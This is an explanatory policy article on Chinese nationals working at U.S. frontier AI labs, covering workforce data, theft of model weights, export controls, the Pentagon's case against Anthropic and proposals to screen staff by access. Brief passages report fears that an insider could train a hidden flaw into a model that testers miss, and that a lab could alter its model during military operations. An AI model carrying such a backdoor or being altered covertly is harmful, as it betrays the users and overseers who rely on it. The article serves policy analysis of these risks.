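# Chinese nationals in U.S. frontier AI labs: security, export controls and loyalty

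## Who works in American AI labs and why their nationality matters

A handful of American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the world's most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. They recruit from around the world, and no foreign country has produced more of America's leading AI researchers than China. The U.S. lead in AI depends heavily on these researchers, but Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a race between nations, and some officials see the same people as a risk that American advances will leak to China. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a U.S. export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to bar its foreign employees from two of its models for more than two weeks. The position of Chinese researchers then became an urgent question for every lab.

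The best recent measure of the Chinese presence comes from The Economist, which in 2026 traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at the December 2025 NeurIPS, the field's largest and most prestigious conference. About 35 percent of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and about as many had earned theirs in the United States.

That figure is sound for what it measures, but it covers universities as well as companies, and it is based on where people went to college, not their citizenship. The security debate is about the citizenship or loyalties of people at a few companies. People quote public numbers on this with much more confidence than the limited data justify.

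### Counting by papers and degrees

Policy writing more often cites a higher figure of about 70 percent, which counts leading U.S.-based AI researchers who are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a report by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in July 2023. Abdulla and Chahal drew up three lists of 100 researchers with American affiliations: those with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, those with the most citations, and those with the highest h-index (a score of 40 means that 40 of a person's papers have at least 40 citations each). The lists overlapped, which left 217 people. Using CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public pages, Abdulla and Chahal found that at least 152 of them, or 70 percent, were born or educated abroad. Fifty of the 217, a little under a quarter,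 came from China.

The number is real, but it describes an older and more academic group than the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent of the 217 worked mainly at universities in those years. Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated were over 45, and many probably moved to the United States before 2010, long enough ago to have become citizens. The category is also broad enough to include an American with a doctorate from Oxford. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status.

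*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute, sorted authors in a sample of NeurIPS 2022 papers by the country of their first degree. Of all authors, 47 percent had earned that degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among authors at American institutions, 38 percent had first degrees from China, up from 27 percent, and 37 percent had American ones, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. Those two shares add up to the 75 percent that MacroPolo itself gives for the two groups combined, so the 38 percent looks right.

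The 38 percent figure is still an estimate from a small sample. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists 186 papers with 867 authors, and a margin of error of 7 percent for the conference as a whole. The margin is larger for any subgroup, such as authors at American institutions. The rise from 27 to 38 percent is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The Economist's later figure of 35 percent, from a sample more than four times as large, is consistent with the share having levelled off at somewhat over a third.

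A second 38 percent figure is in circulation, but it is unreliable. Just Security credits MacroPolo's tracker with finding that 38 percent of *all* authors at leading conferences in 2024 had Chinese first degrees, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work at U.S. institutions. Both findings match *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page labeled "Version 3.0" that MacroPolo very likely did not make. In a closing notice at the same web address, MacroPolo announced that it would publish no new work there. A companion article on the site, Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot (2020), *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, is dated June 2020 but cites a 2024 conference, so someone has rewritten it since.

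That rewritten article does at least show what the 72 percent is a percentage of. It gives 1,264 as the number of China-educated people at American institutions, which is 72 percent of about 1,756. That total is 38 percent of the 4,622 researchers in the site's sample. The sample is hard to believe. The site lists 9,087 accepted papers from three conferences but only 4,622 authors, about one for every two papers, while MacroPolo's sample for 2022 had between four and five authors per paper. Some people write several papers, but far too few do to explain the difference. The site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, repeats the 72 percent, this time next to a Chinese share of 47 percent.

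Better data also contradict the 72 percent figure. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses the original MacroPolo sample, which Sheehan helped build. In 2019, 56 percent of the China-educated authors in that sample were at American institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. The Economist found that by 2025, 68 percent of China-educated authors were in China, which leaves at most 32 percent in the United States and all other countries combined. The 72 percent figure and the 38 percent figure cited with it are best not used.

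Even the good numbers are based on where people studied, not on their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree a rough proxy for country of origin, and it errs in both directions. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of a core member of the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who grew up in China, finished high school in Nanjing and then went to Berkeley. A count by first degree would classify that person as American and a Tsinghua University graduate who became a U.S. citizen ten years ago as Chinese. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) does count by citizenship, and its figures show that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities. But those figures cover new graduates from every country, not lab staff.

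Conference papers are also a poor guide to who works in the labs. The Economist itself warns that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while America's best talent is gathering in companies that keep their work secret. Of the 87 China-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang could still place at American institutions in 2025, only 41 worked for a company.

### What is known about single companies

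The labs publish no figures on the nationality of their staff, so outsiders rely on a memo, some credit lists and a few remarks by people in a position to know.

When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence team in June 2025, all 11 of its first recruits were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by the New York Times (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). This is the most reliable account of the team. A longer list of 44 names, half of them from China, is much weaker evidence because it came from a social media user who credited an anonymous employee (NDTV, *List of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team revealed*). The Economist and other newspapers have repeated the list, but that does not make it more reliable. Metz and Tan also report that Meta won approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas (the main visa for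 skilled workers) in 2025, second only to Amazon, but that total covers the whole company and every nationality.

The Economist looked up the 483 people credited with contributing to OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share among researchers could well be higher, because the credits include marketing, design and leadership staff. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of its employees were not U.S. citizens, including Chinese nationals. The Washington Post reported the remark, and the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) gives no number.

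There is even less information about Anthropic. According to the same Washington Post report, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers in March 2026 that the department's concerns included the company's reliance on staff with ties to China. "Ties to China" is a broad phrase that could describe a Chinese citizen or someone with a grandparent in China.

Published shares for single companies range from 15 percent at OpenAI to seven in 11 at Meta. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two companies, because the OpenAI count covers everyone credited on a product and classifies them by their degrees, while the Meta count covers a few star researchers and classifies them by birthplace.

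### Four groups that share a label

"Chinese researchers" can mean citizens of the People's Republic of China (PRC) working in the United States on visas, PRC citizens with green cards, naturalized Americans born in China, or Americans of Chinese descent who have been U.S. citizens since birth. People debating the issue constantly switch between these meanings, which matters because the rules under discussion apply to different groups.

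Picture one engineer from each group, all on the same team and able to open the same files. Four different rules would sort them like this:

| Rule | On a visa | Green card | Naturalized, born in China | Born in the U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Hiring U.S. citizens only | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
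| A bar by country of birth | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Screening for foreign ties | Depends on ties | Depends on ties | Depends on ties | Depends on ties |

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The legal definition of "foreign person" excludes green-card holders and protected persons such as refugees, so on this team only the engineer with the visa needs a license. In October 2026, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire revived the call to hire only citizens, according to Slashdot, citing the Washington Post. That policy would also exclude the green-card holder and every Canadian or Indian colleague who has not naturalized.

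Employers can instead screen for foreign ties. Just Security describes a version of this already in the U.S. arms-export rules, in which the employer looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial links. Such a test could flag any or none of the four engineers, and it could also flag a U.S.-born colleague who co-owns a factory in Shenzhen.

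Rules based on citizenship or birthplace would not restrict the engineer born in the United States, who could still face suspicion. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identify as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the U.S. government. This category includes people from all four groups.

None of the workforce statistics separates visa holders, green-card holders and naturalized citizens, and a researcher with a Chinese first degree may be any of the three. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many researchers a given rule would take off their work, so officials who propose one are guessing at how much it would disrupt the labs.

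### What a lab has that is worth stealing

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, but the resulting weights are stored in files that can be copied. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can strip out its safeguards. Few employees need to handle the weights directly, and most of those who do are engineers who run the training clusters and the systems that serve the model to customers. Just Security puts the people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards in the smallest and most sensitive group of staff.

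Source code is the software that prepares the data, runs the training and serves the finished model. Far more people need it, since researchers and engineers work in it every day. A thief who has the code but not the weights must still find the chips and data to train the model.

Training methods include which data to mix in what proportion, which settings keep a large run stable, and which promising ideas failed. The researchers who design and run experiments know these details best, but the details also spread through internal documents and chat, which makes them hard to keep secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Metz and Tan, in their article on Chinese talent, cite this as proof that fears of theft by Chinese nationals "are not unfounded", but their account of the break-in mentions no employee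 of any nationality.

An employee can get sensitive information from an unreleased model without copying any file. Internal versions are usually more capable than public ones and refuse fewer requests. Someone who tests whether a new model can help build a chemical weapon or break into a computer network may receive answers that export law controls. A log of file access would not record this, so Just Security recommends that labs record what staff type into internal models and what the models output. This applies to staff who run safety and security evaluations and to anyone else whose role comes with early access.

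Executives and the people in their meetings also know the company's plans: what it will build next, when, and with whose money. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that an engineer hid a recorder in a conference room where executives often discussed proprietary research and product plans. The engineer had no authority to attend those meetings. An ordinary badge got him near the room, so a list of people with official access to plans can leave out others who are able to reach them.

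The last item is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads and no file transfer records. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives the example of knowing which research questions are useful. Anybody who has done the work has this knowledge. A company cannot take it back when an employee leaves, and every researcher who changes jobs takes some along, usually lawfully. It is the hardest asset to protect, and a researcher who returns to China can transfer it as effectively as a thief could.

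*Insider risk* is the chance that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage. It includes both people who join a company to spy and loyal employees who come under pressure years later. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of both dangers when it filed to go public in 2026. The company said that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs, and that state-backed actors and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. Nationality matters to the second danger because a government may be able to put more pressure on its own citizens, or on people with family in its territory, than on anyone else.

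The labs are plainly worried about espionage. Constantin, drawing on the Financial Times, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices, and a Meta building for the superintelligence team that even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025, while OpenAI hired 22, compared with nine. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that U.S. agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. This evidence shows how seriously companies and officials take the threat, but not how much has been stolen or who stole it.

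### Three views

Some people would restrict access by nationality. Administration officials floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security. Others, including contributors to Just Security, would match screening to each person's access, so that the few who can move model weights are vetted closely and most of their colleagues lightly. A third group rejects the idea that nationality is a sign of disloyalty, and argues that treating it as one wrongs the people concerned and drives away researchers the labs need.

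## The case for restricting access by nationality

Most people who want to keep Chinese citizens away from advanced AI argue that Beijing can turn even an honest person into a source, and that employers cannot tell in advance who will give way. In a January 2026 letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators wrote that even scientists with no apparent tie to the Chinese government "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime" to hand over what they learn in American laboratories.

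### How the argument runs

The argument starts from China's National Intelligence Law, which since 2017 has required citizens to assist the country's intelligence agencies. An American can refuse a CIA request for help, but a Chinese citizen who refuses a similar request from Beijing violates a legal duty and has no independent court to turn to.

Chinese police can also put pressure on a researcher in San Francisco, whom they cannot arrest, by visiting the researcher's parents in Chengdu. In a case that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn brought in 2020, people working for the Chinese government flew a New Jersey man's elderly father over from China to press the son to return. A jury convicted three of the defendants in 2023. The operation was part of a campaign to bring home people whom Beijing accuses of corruption and other crimes. It is proof that Beijing has used relatives in this way,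 but little evidence of how often it does so to get trade secrets from engineers.

Vetting is a poor defense against this kind of pressure because a background check covers a person's past, and someone with a clean record can still be threatened later. According to MeriTalk, the senators also complained that more Chinese nationals arrive at the government's laboratories than screeners can handle, and that screeners may miss ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 98 million members.

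A company that loses its model weights cannot get them back, so a single failure may be enough to do the damage. Small individual risks also add up. If a lab employs 300 PRC nationals and each has a 1 percent chance of giving way to pressure in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. At that level of risk, an employer could trust each of these employees and still want a rule that covers all of them.

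The numbers are invented, though, and the conclusion depends on them. Nobody has published a measured rate. If each person's yearly chance of giving way is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the 300 does so falls to about 3 percent. The calculation also assumes that all 300 can reach something worth stealing. If only ten can reach the weights, a 1 percent risk each gives about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them gives way. Tighter access would therefore remove most of the danger to the weights without a nationality rule. It would do much less to protect the know-how that all 300 have, so the case for a nationality rule is stronger there.

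Citizenship is also an imperfect guide to who is exposed to pressure from the Chinese government. China does not recognize dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and naturalizes there automatically loses Chinese citizenship. A citizenship test would therefore clear a new American with parents in Wuhan, even though the police can still visit those parents, and exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. Supporters of a nationality rule can fairly reply that an employer can check a passport in a minute, while investigating someone's relatives and their troubles is slow, intrusive and easy to get wrong.

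### What the intelligence law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, as translated by China Law Translate, provides that all organizations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask citizens for this help, and Article 10 allows the agencies to operate inside and outside China. Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work, which include up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law sets no separate penalty for failing to help.

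Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law does not mention territory, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to citizens abroad. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security law, argued in the online journal Lawfare in 2017 that the law shifted citizens' duties from defense, such as helping to catch foreign spies, toward offense. On his reading, a Chinese citizen with access to foreign secrets is an obvious person for Chinese intelligence agencies to ask for help.

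Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun took a much narrower view in a 2018 opinion for Huawei, which was trying to persuade American regulators that Beijing could not order it to spy. They argued that the law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the opinion in 2019. He mainly argued that the wording offers little protection in practice, since a company could hardly go to a Chinese court to resist such a demand.

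Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Americans read too much into Article 7. He also thought the wording hardly matters, because the authorities can pressure people with or without it.

Clarke and Daum make the coercion argument look stronger and the legal argument weaker. If Beijing can pressure people regardless of the statute, then repealing Article 7 would make nobody safer, and citing it proves little about any particular researcher. The risk depends on whether the state has leverage over that person through relatives, property or a planned trip home. Many PRC citizens abroad are exposed in at least one of these ways, and so are many former citizens.

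### Who has asked for restrictions

The most sweeping demands concern the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which are government research centers rather than companies. The laboratories matter to the AI debate because of the Genesis Mission, a program launched by executive order in November 2025 to build a shared AI and supercomputing platform across them. Cotton's January letter asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from "any national laboratory site, information, or technology." The senators counted 3,200 Chinese nationals approved for access in fiscal year 2024, a figure that excluded green-card holders, who they thought might add hundreds or thousands more.

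The letter's signers also went well beyond the coercion argument, writing that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". Press accounts of the letter include no evidence for this prediction about every Chinese national. MeriTalk contrasted it with an FBI statement that "the adversary is not the Chinese people or people of Chinese descent".

The senators' case has some historical support. The Washington Times recalled that Chinese spies targeted the nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, and reported that the CIA believed the United States had lost secrets on every warhead it had deployed. In a more careful 1999 damage assessment, the intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern warheads, but that nobody could determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from open publications,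 contacts between scientists or its own work.

MeriTalk also cites a private intelligence report that counted 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and then returned to Chinese universities and institutes between 1987 and 2021. This is good evidence that people take know-how with them when they move, but it is not evidence of coercion, since a scientist may go home for a better job or to be near family without breaking any law. A ban would have stopped these scientists from learning anything at Los Alamos, but the laboratory would also have lost their work.

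In June 2026 Cotton wrote to Wright again, this time with Mike Lee of Utah. According to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), they cited department data for fiscal year 2025:

| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Formal employment positions | 2,100 |
| Uses of laboratory facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

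These rows can't be added to get a number of people, because one scientist on a long assignment may use a facility dozens of times. The visits and long assignments total about 3,200, the same as the January figure for the year before, so access may have stayed level if the figures in both letters measure the same thing. The 2,100 employees may include many of the green-card holders whom the January figure left out.

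Cotton and Lee described the numbers as "a systemic exposure of our National Labs". But the figures measure how many Chinese nationals have access, and we can learn little about access to secrets by counting visits to a particle accelerator or a materials laboratory. The senators also asked whether Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled technology, whether the department planned to limit their part in unclassified research, and how its security rules took account of the National Intelligence Law. Answers to those questions would be much more useful than the totals for judging the risk.

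Cotton and Lee also introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025. It would restrict access to the Energy Department's laboratories for citizens of countries that the United States treats as adversaries. As they describe it, the bill would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Fifteen months later, they were still citing it as a proposal while asking the department to act on its own authority.

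In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana sent identical letters to Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, the senators asked nine questions and requested answers by May 20. They asked how many PRC nationals each company employed and how many of them had "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets". They also asked how each company vetted and monitored people in sensitive roles and what help it wanted from the government.

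Grassley and Banks asked for information, not a ban, and their question about weights is the best anyone in Congress has asked the labs. A company with 400 Chinese employees, two of whom can reach the weights, has a very different problem from a company with 40 who all can. Outsiders still cannot tell which description fits which lab. The phrase "indirect privileged access" is also ambiguous, so a lab could count only the engineers who administer its training clusters or everyone whose code runs on them.

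Palmer Luckey and Shaun Maguire's call to hire only U.S. citizens gained attention after the arrest of the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI recording case. The rule would have excluded that engineer, but it does not fit the argument that Beijing can coerce employees through their families. It would exclude Canadians, whose families Beijing normally cannot pressure, and admit naturalized Americans with parents in China. The labs probably could not adopt the rule on their own, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject green-card holders for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

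### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The argument about Chinese staff reached the courts through a dispute over how the Defense Department could use Anthropic's model Claude. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The department issued the formal designations on March 3 under two statutes, both meant to keep out suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the appeals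 court in Washington, D.C.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment, dated March 2. It contained the government's entire rationale, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might get worse over time, and that the company had become hostile in the press. Lin's account of the memo does not mention foreign employees.

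On March 17, two weeks after the designation, Michael added in a declaration opposing Anthropic's request for an injunction that the company's reliance on foreign staff, including people from the PRC, increased the risk. He acknowledged that other leading labs had similar workforces, but said that their security and their conduct toward the department offset the risk.

Cotton's concern in the senators' letters is theft, while supply chain law is mainly about sabotage. An engineer under pressure from Beijing might train a hidden flaw into a model before the Pentagon receives it, and testers might miss the flaw because nobody can read a model's behavior directly from its weights. A military customer can reasonably worry about this. But the risk applies to any lab with PRC nationals on its training staff, so Michael's case against Anthropic in particular depends on the claim that other labs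 offset the risk and Anthropic does not.

The evidence on security is against that claim. Lin records that the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that the department had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or see what users type. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. By the summer the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael pointed out in a later declaration that some Anthropic engineers with security clearances could work on models inside the department. Anthropic answered that they would do so only with the department's permission and under its supervision. A PRC national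 is very unlikely to be among them, because the government reserves full security clearances for citizens.

That leaves Anthropic's conduct. The Pentagon was angry about the company's refusal of the contract terms, its public statements, and an executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation. None of this involved China, and the company had been stricter on China than the law required. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic cut off companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their operations in other countries.

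A more charitable reading of Michael's distinction is that a lab on good terms with the Pentagon might report a suspicious employee quickly and take advice on what to do, which would make the same workforce less dangerous. But if that was his reasoning, the government needed some sign that Anthropic would hide such a problem or handle it badly, and Lin mentions none in a long review of the record.

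Anthropic addressed the staffing argument in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case in April. It pointed out that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals. Its better argument started from the government's statement to the California court that it would have taken none of these actions if Anthropic had accepted its contract term. Accepting the term would not have changed who worked at Anthropic, so if PRC nationals there were a serious threat to military systems, they would have been just as serious a threat after a deal.

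The government later argued, in a summer filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. The government's argument is consistent with a fear of sabotage, but it does not fit what officials did. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth let the military keep using Claude for up to six months, and by April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Officials who feared that Chinese employees had compromised the company would probably not have done any of these things.

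A group of former senior national security officials told the Washington court that the designation was a pretext. According to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026), their brief bases this on the sequence of demands, threats, Anthropic's refusal, and then a sudden announcement on social media without the process that the statute requires. The officials were arguing about motive, not about Chinese staff, but a pretext would explain why the Pentagon acted against only one company over a risk that it saw across the industry.

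Lin reached a similar conclusion on August 27. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and exceeded the statute, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the official reasons appeared pretextual. She did not weigh the nationality of Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

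The Washington court, reviewing the designation under the other statute, reached the opposite conclusion and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the military considered lawful and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Pentagon may now remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's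 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November.

The September ruling is a victory for the Pentagon but a weak precedent for restricting people by nationality. Katsas described a fear that Anthropic's leaders would act on their principles, which is unrelated to whether Beijing can threaten an engineer's parents. The ruling could still affect Chinese staff indirectly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the decision for widening what can count as a supply chain risk. If judges will accept a reasonable fear about a supplier's future behavior, officials may next ask them to accept a fear about whom the supplier employs. A lab that sells to the military would then have a strong reason to keep PRC nationals off its most sensitive work,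 even if Congress never requires it.

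## The case for screening each person according to their access

An American who can copy a model's weights could do a lab far more harm than a Chinese citizen who designs the buttons on its app. For this reason, supporters of screening by access want labs to keep hiring from abroad and to check each employee in proportion to the damage their job would let them do.

Khawam and Schnabel, of the Law Reform Institute, made the fullest case for screening each person according to their access in Just Security in July 2026, a few weeks after the June export order. They want every frontier lab whose foreign staff might access controlled information to adopt a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and research universities have used such plans for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security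 (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most U.S. export controls, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel's additions mostly concern personnel screening.

The companies also have reason to want this kind of screening because they could not staff themselves under a ban. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a security conference that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons", according to ClearanceJobs. If she used the term as export law does, counting green-card holders as U.S. persons, a rule against foreign persons could take about half of OpenAI's researchers off their work. Her figure is approximate, and she did not say how many of those researchers are Chinese, but it is a better guide to the likely disruption than any count of degrees.

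Qasar Younis, who runs Applied Intuition, a company with close ties to the Pentagon, defends foreign hiring but wants restrictions based on country rather than access. Fortune quotes him asking for immigration policies that "specifically address China or other countries, other adversaries, but not everybody". Such policies would spare Canadians and Indians, and are closer to the senators' position than to Khawam and Schnabel's.

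### One employee in four jobs

Suppose a lab hires a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa and moves her through four jobs over several years. Her passport and her family in Xi'an stay the same. Under Khawam and Schnabel's plan, the lab's treatment of her would change roughly as the table shows. The checks and the logging of prompts come from their plan, and the other entries are ordinary security practice that fits it.

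| Job | What the lab checks | What it logs | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Visa status and government lists of restricted people and organizations | Access to files and code | Unreleased models, weapons-related tests, weights |
| Researcher who queries unreleased models | The same, plus travel, contacts and financial ties | Every prompt and answer | Weights, and controlled information she has no license for |
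| Evaluator of weapons-related abilities | The same as for the researcher | Every prompt and answer | Tests designed to draw out weapons information, because she is a Chinese national |
| Engineer who can move weights | A detailed questionnaire on foreign influence and finances, then repeated checks | Every access to the weights | The power to copy weights alone |

A product engineer would hardly notice the screening. The lab confirms her status, checks her name against the lists and gives her the app's code. Khawam and Schnabel think most employees need no more screening than this.

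Research on unreleased models is harder to police, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading American developers for this, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Working with a specialist in arms-export rules, the institute asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would likely count as controlled. Nobody tested the answers by building anything, so some may have been wrong. Still, a single researcher's question to an internal model could cause a lab to violate export rules.

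This is why the plan has the lab log every prompt and answer. The log is mostly useful afterward, because an expert can need hours to decide whether a technical answer falls under export law, and a lab cannot review thousands of employees' chats that closely as they happen. Software can flag unusual chats. The log also deters people who know about it and gives investigators a record to examine once they suspect someone.

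The group that needs this screening may be much larger than Khawam and Schnabel suggest. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. If every engineer at a lab writes code with an unreleased model, nearly the whole technical staff would have to answer questions about foreign contacts. The lab should probably shrink the group by giving most people a version with its safeguards left on.

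Even with a clean record, the Chinese researcher would not be allowed to do all of the evaluator's job. Someone who tests whether a model can help design a weapon may receive information covered by arms-export rules, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses to share such information with Chinese nationals. A Canadian colleague could at least apply for a license. Labs cannot always tell beforehand which rules a model's answer will fall under, so Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw out weapons information, while leaving them their general access to models. Their plan therefore still includes a narrow nationality rule, which existing law forces on the labs.

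People with access to model weights need the closest checks, though the weights are also where technical controls help most. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, so copying them out takes time and a lab has a chance of noticing. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and that it required a second person to approve access to the weights. But the security standard it adopted that month was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to those systems, so labs have to rely heavily on vetting to guard against them.

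Access tiers protect training methods least. Toner notes that a training secret may fit in a single sentence. Khawam and Schnabel rank jobs by what a person can do with models and weights. A researcher who knows why the last three training runs failed would rank in the middle of their scale, even if a Chinese competitor would value that knowledge more than anything she could copy. Closer screening might catch someone who had already agreed to pass it on, but it would do nothing about a researcher who moves back to China with that knowledge.

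### Tests borrowed from government

Khawam and Schnabel take their middle check from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and related technical data. Section 126.18 covers a foreign company that already has permission to receive American defense data and wants to share it with employees from other countries. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which include China. The screening covers travel, contacts and business ties, as well as keeping a home in such a country or drawing a salary from there. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

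The State Department wrote this exemption for foreign firms, such as a British aerospace company that employs an Indian engineer. The test's questions are reasonable ones for an American lab to use, but using them does not give the lab legal permission to share anything with its own foreign staff.

The questions also work badly for the people at the center of this debate. The regulation counts continuing contact with *nationals* of the country, and nearly every Chinese citizen in California keeps in touch with their parents, who are usually Chinese nationals. A lab that applied the test as written would flag almost all of its Chinese employees and many Chinese Americans, so a question about foreign contacts can easily become a proxy for ancestry. The same test would pass an engineer who had a gambling debt but no relatives abroad.

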